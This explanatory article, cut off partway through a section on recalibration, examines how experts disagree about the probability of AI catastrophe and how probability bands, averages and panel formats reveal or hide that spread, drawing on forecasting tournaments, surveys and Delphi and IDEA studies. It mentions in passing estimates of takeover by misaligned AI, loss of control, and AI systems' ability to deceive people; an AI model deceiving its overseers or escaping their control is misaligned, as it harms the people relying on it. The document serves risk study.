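# Expert disagreement about the risk of AI catastrophe, and what probability bands show or hide of it

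## Probability bands, the groups who are asked, and three ways to report a split panel

Several of the main surveys define an AI catastrophe as an event in which artificial intelligence causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Nothing like it has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. The available estimates are judgements, and they vary widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Experts in the institute's regular surveys put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, a less extreme event than extinction, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

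Some risk assessors report a range of probabilities, called a band and usually a factor of ten wide, instead of a single figure. This works well enough when all the experts' estimates fall in the same band. When they don't, the assessor can choose one band for the whole panel, widen the band to cover every estimate, give each group of experts its own band, or decline to give a number. Depending on that choice, a minister or a company board may draw quite different conclusions from the same answers.

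### Orders of magnitude, averages and percentiles

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chance of 1 in 10 is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than a chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance of rolling a six with one die is 1 in 6, and the chance that lightning strikes a given person in a given year is below 1 in a million, so the two differ by more than five orders of magnitude.

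A linear scale hides differences between very small probabilities. On a one-metre ruler marked from 0% to 100%, a probability of 1 in 10,000 sits a tenth of a millimetre from the end, and the eye cannot separate it from 1 in 10 million. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, the two are three steps apart. But a logarithmic scale has no zero, so it cannot show how far a researcher who answers 0% is from one who answers 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, plotted the answers of 1,321 AI researchers on a logarithmic scale and had to place every answer of 0.1% or less, including zeros, at the bottom of the axis.

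The same researchers' answers show why it matters which average a report quotes. Their median, the middle answer when all are lined up from lowest to highest, was 5%. Their mean, the sum of all answers divided by the number of people, was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers, which raise a mean but barely affect a median. Percentiles describe other positions in the line. The 5th percentile, 5% of the way up from the lowest answer, was 0%, and the 95th percentile, 95% of the way up, was 70%.

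Percentiles can also describe a single forecaster's uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked each expert for a middle estimate and a 25th percentile of the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The typical answers were 18% and 9%, so the typical expert saw a 75% chance that the share would reach at least 9%. Kauk's 0% to 70% instead describes disagreement between people, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge what the experts know.

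### Why assessors use bands

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes both remarks with approval. Nobody can tell a 2.13% chance of an unprecedented event from a 2.2% chance, so an estimate of 2.13% is falsely precise. The main reason for using coarse ranges is to avoid this false precision.

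Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues make the argument in most detail in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use to estimate the chance of rare accidents. The assessor breaks a scenario into steps and estimates the chance of each: that an AI system has some dangerous capability, that somebody misuses it if so, and that harm follows from the misuse. Multiplying the three gives the chance of the whole scenario within a stated period, such as one year or five. For a reactor, failure records can supply some of these numbers. Such records mostly don't exist for advanced AI, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose from a fixed list of likelihood levels. The width of a level serves as the error estimate, so assessors don't have to construct one for every figure.

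| Level | Odds | Percent | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | 10% to 100% | A six with one die (1 in 6) |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1% to 10% | A double six with two dice (1 in 36) |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1% to 1% | Seven heads in a row (1 in 128) |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Four of a kind in a dealt poker hand (1 in 4,165) |
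| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Three double sixes in a row (1 in 46,656) |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001% to 0.001% | A royal flush on the deal (1 in 649,740) |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0.00001% to 0.0001% | Twenty heads in a row (1 in 1,048,576) |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.000001% to 0.00001% | A dinosaur-killing asteroid hitting Earth in a given year |
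| LL-0 | Rarer than 1 in a trillion | Effectively zero | Building a perpetual motion machine |

Most of the comparisons come from Wisakanto and colleagues, but a few are in different rows here to match the arithmetic. Their list puts three consecutive double sixes at LL-6, two levels too high, and seven consecutive heads at LL-7, one level too high. Such slips are easy to make because few people have any feel for the difference between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000. The same must be true of experts who place an unprecedented event on the scale.

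An estimate of 1 in a billion has no level on this scale, because LL-1 goes no lower than 1 in 100 million and LL-0 goes no higher than 1 in a trillion. Estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall in different levels, although nobody could defend so fine a distinction. LL-8, however, includes both an estimate of 12% and near certainty. Round numbers fall exactly on the edges, such as 1 in 10,000, which is both the bottom of LL-5 and the top of LL-4. Wisakanto and colleagues label each level by its lower limit when they combine likelihood with severity, so an edge value most naturally belongs in the higher level.

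### Who gives the estimates

Murphy and colleagues reserve the term "superforecaster" for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits them with accuracy "over short time horizons", which here means up to two years, but nobody yet has a record on questions about 2100.

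A domain expert is someone who works professionally on the subject of the forecast, here AI or catastrophic risk. Who counts as one depends on who recruits the panel. For a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related fields, but only about 30 AI specialists answered the AI questions. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about human extinction is common. Murphy and colleagues drew their 339 experts from a wider pool that includes much-cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The median from one of these expert groups therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other, even though both are called "experts". *Subjective-probability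 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the plainer terms "specialists" and "generalists" for the two sides of the 2022 tournament.

Developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the people who speak for them. Their best-known estimates come from interviews and posts rather than questionnaires, and often lack an exact definition of the event. Harford reports one from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave AI a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Harford also points out that people publish predictions for reasons besides accuracy, such as getting attention. Developers overlap with domain experts as a group, since a safety researcher at an AI company could reasonably be counted in either.

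### Catastrophe and extinction

In the 2022 tournament, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Estimates depended heavily on which outcome forecasters were asked about. According to an account that the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median was 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 0.0001% for AI-caused extinction by the same year, a hundredfold difference. The domain experts' medians were 0.35% and 0.02%, roughly a seventeenfold difference.

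Other surveys use different thresholds. The organisers of a round of questions in May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, kept the 10% threshold for catastrophe but also asked about a "major harm event", which needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought such an event 62% likely by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate AI risks and counted as catastrophic anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to institutions. Those experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. This does not contradict a panel that puts catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, because that panel's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or about 800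 million people.

The AI researchers in Kauk's comparison answered yet another question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That would include an outcome in which everybody survives but humanity permanently loses control of its future, which the tournament would not count as a catastrophe. From here on, catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, unless a study defines it otherwise.

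### One panel, three formats

In a hypothetical panel, five people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe over the same period. Two are generalists of the superforecaster type, two are domain experts and one speaks for a developer.

| Panel member | Estimate | Percent | Likelihood level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generalist | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | LL-2 |
| Second generalist | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | LL-5 |
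| First domain expert | 1 in 250 | 0.4% | LL-6 |
| Second domain expert | 3 in 100 | 3% | LL-7 |
| Developer | 1 in 5 | 20% | LL-8 |

The panel is invented, but some of its estimates match or come close to real ones. The second generalist's 1 in 10,000 equals the superforecasters' 2022 median for catastrophe by 2030, and the first domain expert's 1 in 250 is near the domain experts' median for the same question. No two members share a level, and the highest estimate is two million times the lowest. An assessor now has to report these estimates to someone who will see only the result. What can that reader learn from it, and what information is lost?

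A consensus band is a single band for the whole panel, reached either by discussion among the members or by a formula the assessor uses to pool their estimates. Suppose the result is LL-6, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which contains the middle estimate. This is short and easy to compare with other risks. But readers can't tell that four of the five members gave estimates outside the band, because the report would be the same if all five had said 1 in 250.

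The widest band runs from the lowest estimate on the panel to the highest, here from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5. It includes everyone and makes it obvious that the panel seriously disagrees. But only two people determine it. The other three could all move close to the developer's estimate, or all move close to the first generalist's, without changing the band. A single eccentric answer can stretch it, and a big survey usually has at least one. Kauk notes that the AI researchers' individual answers ran from 0% to 100%, so their widest band would rule out nothing.

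The assessor can report a separate band for each group. The generalists' band is 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, and the domain experts' is 1 in 250 to 3 in 100. The developer's single estimate has no spread, so the assessor reports the probability level it falls in, 1 in 10 to 1 in 1. The reader can see that the groups don't overlap and that the estimates rise from the generalists to the developer, but still can't tell why they differ or whom to believe. The generalists' band also covers a thousandfold disagreement within that group. The developer's band rests on one person, and the reader won't know this unless the assessor reports the number of people in each group.

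After the assessor has chosen a band, converting it to a risk level can also hide some of the disagreement. Wisakanto and colleagues combine each likelihood level with a severity level to get a risk level from 0 to 9. Their top severity level starts at 500 million deaths, so it includes a catastrophe under the 10% definition. At that severity, the first generalist's estimate gives a risk level of 6, the second generalist's and the first domain expert's give 8, and the other two give 9. A reader who sees only the risk levels would think the panel roughly agreed.

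## How far apart the estimates are

On the five-forecaster panel, the highest estimate is two million times the lowest, and real panels can disagree by far more. In 2022, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero. Yet the median superforecaster and the median AI expert differed only by a factor of eight on the same question. Someone who says the experts are "orders of magnitude apart" could mean either comparison, and the two give very different pictures of the disagreement.

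### The 2022 tournament

Both figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar gives the two counts the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.)

The tournament had 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

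Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because nobody will know for decades who was right. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a personal estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted these answers best got the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments, so participants had reason both to understand the other side and to persuade it.

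Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The medians below therefore come from people who had heard the opposing case at length, so the differences are hard to attribute to haste or ignorance of the arguments.

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
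| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.62 |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.27 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.87 |

The group medians differ by more than a hundredfold only for extinction at the shortest horizon. For both outcomes by 2100, they differ by less than tenfold and would fall in neighbouring bands on a scale where each band spans a factor of ten.

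The gap between the estimates, in percentage points, is wider for later dates. A government that multiplies probabilities by deaths should worry more about the ten-point difference over catastrophe by 2100 than about the 0.02-point difference over extinction by 2030, even though the ratio between the estimates is over thirty times as large for extinction by 2030.

The ratio shrinks because the superforecasters' estimates rise faster. Their median for extinction rises 3,800-fold between 2030 and 2100, while the AI experts' rises 150-fold. Part of the reason is probably that the teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist within each period. Someone who doubts that it will exist by 2030 has to give a tiny probability for 2030 but not for 2100.

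In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that under this assumption the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. Disagreement about when AGI arrives therefore seems to explain a modest part of the gap, though only 23 experts answered and a few different answers could have shifted their median.

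Participants also disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. In the teams' written summaries, sceptics made mostly practical arguments. They said that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that millions live in places so remote that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that an AI able to improve itself could acquire means of attack that it lacks today, and that it might need to succeed only once. Remote populations matter a great deal for extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but hardly at all for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity. That may be why the two groups are further apart on extinction than on catastrophe in every year of the table.

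The gap also depends on which forecasters one counts. Among the fifth of forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimates for extinction by 2030 were 0.0001% for superforecasters and 0.0003% for AI experts, a threefold difference instead of a 200-fold one. But that top fifth included only five AI experts, and their median for 2050 was still 40 times the superforecasters'. Some forecasters with good records also give higher estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team known for its results in competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first.

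For a later project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited some people who were concerned about AI and some who were sceptical. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. So a gap of more than a hundredfold can also occur at a long horizon, at least when the organisers sort people by opinion instead of profession. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides together, but they expected one of the best of these to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so much of their disagreement was about this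 century.

Differences over probability also didn't always lead to differences over spending. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but this is consistent with giving AI more money, because a smaller risk may still be more neglected.

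### The spread within each group

The institute published the individual answers, and they vary too widely for a median to describe them well. The superforecasters' non-zero answers on extinction by 2100 span about 11 orders of magnitude. The scale that Wisakanto and colleagues propose spans only eight orders of magnitude between LL-1 and LL-8.

Many of the answers were very low, so the range does not depend on a single outlier. In 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad, a well-known sceptic, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. That estimate would not have placed Thorstad among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters. Measures that ignore the extremes, such as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers, also generally show a spread of at least a factor of ten in every group. The answers about AI varied somewhat more than those about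 nuclear war.

The AI experts agreed more about the risk of extinction by 2100 than by 2030. Most of the 29 gave a probability for 2100 between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, with two people far below the rest. Their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Fifteen specialists in general catastrophic risk showed the same pattern. Their answers for 2100 lay within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, but they differed far more about 2030.

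One possible reason people disagree more about nearer dates is that their disagreements about individual steps multiply. Extinction by 2030 would require several things to go wrong in quick succession, such as somebody building a sufficiently capable system, the system acquiring the means to kill, and nobody stopping it. If one person's estimate for each of five such steps is ten times another's, their overall estimates will differ 100,000-fold. Over a longer period each step becomes more likely, and since no probability can exceed 100%, the higher estimate can't be as many times larger than the lower one.

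Some participants answered exactly zero, which a logarithmic scale cannot show, so the figure of 11 orders of magnitude leaves those answers out. Analysts who want to plot them must substitute a made-up value, such as 1 in a quadrillion, and the apparent spread then depends on that choice. A zero may mean that the forecaster thinks extinction is impossible, or only that they rounded down a very small number. The difference matters to an assessor because nobody could be certain enough about 2100 to justify a literal zero, while a rounded one might stand for 1 in 100,000. The wording and format of a question can also change such answers.

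The largest group medians in the tournament differ by a little over two orders of magnitude, while individuals within a single group differ by ten or eleven. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a range, unlike a median, depends on its two most extreme members. Even so, whether someone is a superforecaster or an AI expert is a weak guide to that person's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later check of the tournament, found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

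The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by Katja Grace and colleagues, has a much larger sample and supplied the researchers' answers that Kauk later plotted. The 5th percentile of its 1,321 answers was 0% and the 95th was 70%, so at least 66 respondents answered zero or a number that rounds to it, and about as many answered 70% or more. All of them were AI researchers answering one identically worded question, so differences in profession can't explain the spread. Some of the spread could come from the question's lack of a deadline, since one respondent may have had the next twenty years in mind and another the whole of the future. The median answer of 5% falls in LL-7 and the mean of 16.2% in LL-8, so the choice of average alone would change the sample's likelihood level.

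AI systems' estimates are much closer together. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models in November 2026. The middle 90% of the answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%, and the researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models probably repeat their training data, which includes published surveys of experts, and their makers' training choices may have narrowed the answers further. Kauk doesn't take the agreement as evidence that the models' estimates are more accurate. An assessor who polled language models instead of people would get a band that looked like a credible consensus, even though the 241 answers are far from independent.

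### The picture in 2026

AI has advanced greatly since the tournament. The best source of newer estimates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in the summer of 2025. Its experts answer new questions every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth round, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe.

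Participants also gave estimates for two scenarios for 2030. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' medians for each scenario, and its later post on automated forecasts includes their medians without any assumption about progress.

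| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

Changing the assumed speed of progress changes the experts' median for 2030 by a factor of more than ten, and their medians for 2050 and 2100 by a factor of five. The fivefold change is nearly as large as the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' 2022 estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about speed, and the two can't be distinguished unless forecasters are asked about each separately.

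In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules before anything worse could happen. A person with this view can expect serious harm from AI and still give a low probability of catastrophe.

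The 2026 experts' medians without a scenario are lower than those of the tournament's AI experts for all three dates. The two groups came from different pools, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The figures for 2030 also cover different lengths of time. The tournament's runs from October 2022 to the end of 2030, a little over eight years, and the panel's runs from June 2026, four and a half years. Spread evenly over those years, the tournament's 0.35% comes to about 0.04% a year and the panel's 0.3% to nearly 0.07%. If the two groups are comparable at all, the yearly risk that experts see before 2031 has gone up by about half.

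The institute's highlights from the ninth wave don't show whether the old gap between experts and superforecasters persists, because they give only the experts' medians for catastrophe. They do give both groups' medians for the much smaller "major harm event", for which 50 deaths are enough. Superforecasters put the probability of such an event by 2050 at 70%, slightly above the experts' 62%.

Other survey waves suggest that the two groups now have similar views of AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they forecast similar levels of progress on most questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since 2025, superforecasters more so. If the 2022 gap came partly from superforecasters'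 doubts about progress, it should have narrowed. But in the 2022 follow-up survey, a sixfold gap remained even when everyone assumed AGI, and people who agree about the risk of 50 deaths can still disagree widely about the risk of 800 million.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts from four leading AI models. It reports that their combined median for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 were close together, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, but their median was three times that of the panel of human experts.

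### What developers have said in public

Estimates from developers don't belong in the same table as those from the tournament and the panel, where everybody estimated the risk of the same event by the same date. Developers mostly choose the event and the period themselves, and no organiser asks them to defend their figures or revise them after debate.

The best-known number is Dario Amodei's 25%, which the news site Axios reported on 17 September 2025 as his "p(doom)", a loose term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. If the number refers to extinction, as the Forecasting Research Institute says, it is about 23 times the AI experts' 2022 median for extinction by 2050 and more than 800 times the superforecasters'. If Amodei meant a broader kind of disaster, the real disagreement is smaller. Evan Hubinger's figure, which Harford reported in 2026, is for a more clearly defined event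 and has a deadline, but "more than 10%" is only a lower limit.

Not everyone who has worked for a developer gives a high number. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, refused to name a probability while he worked there but said extinction by AI was less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Taken literally, that means less than about 1 in a million this century, and Amodei's figure is at least 250,000 times higher. A separate band for developers would therefore be very wide if the assessor counted LeCun and very narrow otherwise.

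Some warnings don't include a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), published on 10 September 2026, quoted Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on making AI systems follow human intentions, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning is serious, but "meaningful" could stand for 1% or for 40%, and loss of control need not kill anyone, so an assessor who put the warning in a probability band would have to supply the number themselves.

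Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that definitions, conditions and time periods vary too much for direct comparison. It also marks people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI as having a conflict of interest. It is hard to guess which way this might bias their estimates. A founder might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or stress it because a technology that dangerous also sounds valuable.

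Developers also tend to expect faster progress. Murphy and colleagues found that their panel forecast much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were claiming. The experts' own risk estimates rise when they assume faster progress, so this difference could explain some of the gap between them and someone like Amodei, but probably not most of it. Even when the experts assume rapid progress, their median estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 is 5%, a fifth of Amodei's figure.

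## The case for one consensus band

A regulator deciding whether a company may release an AI system must eventually say yes or no, however far apart the experts are. Suppose a rule allows release only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. On the five-forecaster panel, the two generalists put the chance below that limit and the other three members put it above. If an assessor reports all five estimates, the regulator has to combine them, and the regulator probably knows less about AI than anyone on the panel. People who favour a consensus band would rather have the panel combine the estimates itself, using a procedure that outsiders can inspect.

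Aviation already has a numerical limit of this kind. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite the US rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly limit a model's capabilities instead, but Murray's team objects that capabilities are only the source of the risk. They want estimates that a regulator can compare with a limit, such as 90% confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year once a model reaches a certain test score.

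They add that a numerical forecast can be clearly wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and losses don't change, its makers have to review it, whereas a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. This argument is good when applied to losses that recur every year, but much weaker when applied to the death of a tenth of humanity, because someone who puts the yearly chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 0.01% both expect next year to pass without a catastrophe.

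Combining estimates also has a statistical advantage. Counted in orders of magnitude, the error of the midpoint between two forecasts on a logarithmic scale is never larger than the forecasters' average error. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000. If one forecaster says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, each is wrong by a factor of 10, but in opposite directions, and the midpoint is exactly right. If they say 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, they are too high by factors of 100 and 10, and the midpoint, about 1 in 32, is too high by a factor of about 32. So anyone who can't tell in advance which forecaster is better should expect to do at least as well with the midpoint as by picking one at random.

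Weather forecasters also combine several models, weighting each by its past skill, which gives well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of models, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. But a weather service can check its forecasts every day, which nobody can do for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Experts who read the same papers and know the same people may also err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

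Finally, a panel that talks before it answers can reduce what Saeri and colleagues call "artificial disagreement", where experts differ because they misunderstood a definition or hadn't thought the question through. For example, the first generalist's 1 in 10 million might be an estimate for human extinction, and reading the definition aloud could then change it by two or three orders of magnitude.

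Some decisions don't require a single risk estimate. If the regulator's limit were 1 in 100 million, every panel member's estimate would exceed it, so the decision wouldn't require a consensus. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, point out that two risk models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the available precautions in the same order. That ranking may be all the decision requires.

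### Delphi: anonymous rounds

In a Delphi study, a facilitator collects estimates and reasons from each expert separately, removes the names, sends everyone a summary and asks for new estimates. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can't give a famous professor's estimate extra weight, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

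Saeri and colleagues ran their study in September, October and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of the 24 kinds of AI risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They could put 50 points on "substantial" and 8 on "catastrophic", for example. They rated only the risks they knew professionally, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. In later rounds they saw histograms of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons. The form already contained their previous answers, which they could change or keep.

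If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results. The highest average, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or help design weapons. Even with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. On Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, every average without new precautions would fall in bands LL-7 or LL-8, so a reader could easily conclude that the experts agreed.

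The numbers are so high partly because Saeri and colleagues set a far lower threshold for catastrophe than the 2022 tournament did. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already caused more damage than that in a year. An expert who answered 10% may have been picturing a year of very high losses from cybercrime, with no deaths.

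The other difficulty is that these averages aren't a consensus in the study's own sense. For ratings of who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90% lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% lay exactly on it. They didn't apply this test to severity, because each expert had given a whole distribution instead of one rating, and they reported means. Most experts' expected harm was near "substantial", which meant up to 99 deaths or up to $100 million in losses. But the experts disagreed most about the tails of the distribution, and differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, which is what a probability band has to report. Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements, and they suggest that opposing experts work on them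 jointly.

The researchers' published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how far the average might move if they drew another sample of similar experts. A hurried reader could mistake intervals like this one for the range of expert opinion. A larger panel would narrow them even if its members agreed no better than before.

### IDEA: private estimates before and after a discussion

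In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their answers as a group, and each privately gives a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. One might answer 5%, 40% and 15%, with 80% confidence. The extra questions are meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who have to name a plausible high and low are less likely to treat their best guess as the only possibility.

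Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the protocol to attacks on small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers broke the risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each would make in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage if all of them do. They then asked the experts how AI at five levels of ability would change these quantities. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group was to write a certain kind of malware with an AI that could solve one named test problem but nothing harder. Each expert gave 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels, with a range and reasons for each. Superforecasters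 led an online workshop between the two rounds.

The experts' estimates still varied widely, especially for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The spread in those estimates grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Estimates of probabilities varied less, though perhaps only because no probability can exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had ignored that value, which is the kind of mistake discussion is supposed to catch.

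The answers must be combined carefully, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each a 10% chance of success while another gives each 50%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 0.1% for the first and 12.5% for the second. If a simulation instead picked an expert at random for every step, about three-quarters of the results would be mixtures, at 0.5% or 2.5%, which neither expert believes. The experts' actual estimates would make up only the remaining quarter, at the two extremes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by picking one expert at random for each run of their simulation, with equal chances for all, and taking every value from that person. After thousands of runs, the results form one distribution that still contains each expert's view.

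This is a good answer to the objection that a single result must hide disagreement. If the experts differ, the distribution is wide, and an assessor can report its width. An assessor who reports only the average, or only the band that contains it, discards that information. The ransomware study was much narrower in scope than a forecast of catastrophe, but its authors still advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

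### Recalibration: the highest estimate that survives

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted their recalibration protocol from Delphi to "reduce extreme variance" among people assessing an AI system. Team members first choose severity and likelihood levels independently. Where their choices differ significantly, they compare their assumptions and look for routes to harm that somebody overlooked. They may then revise their levels, but they don't have to agree fully. The team records the highest remaining estimate, provided it is well justified.

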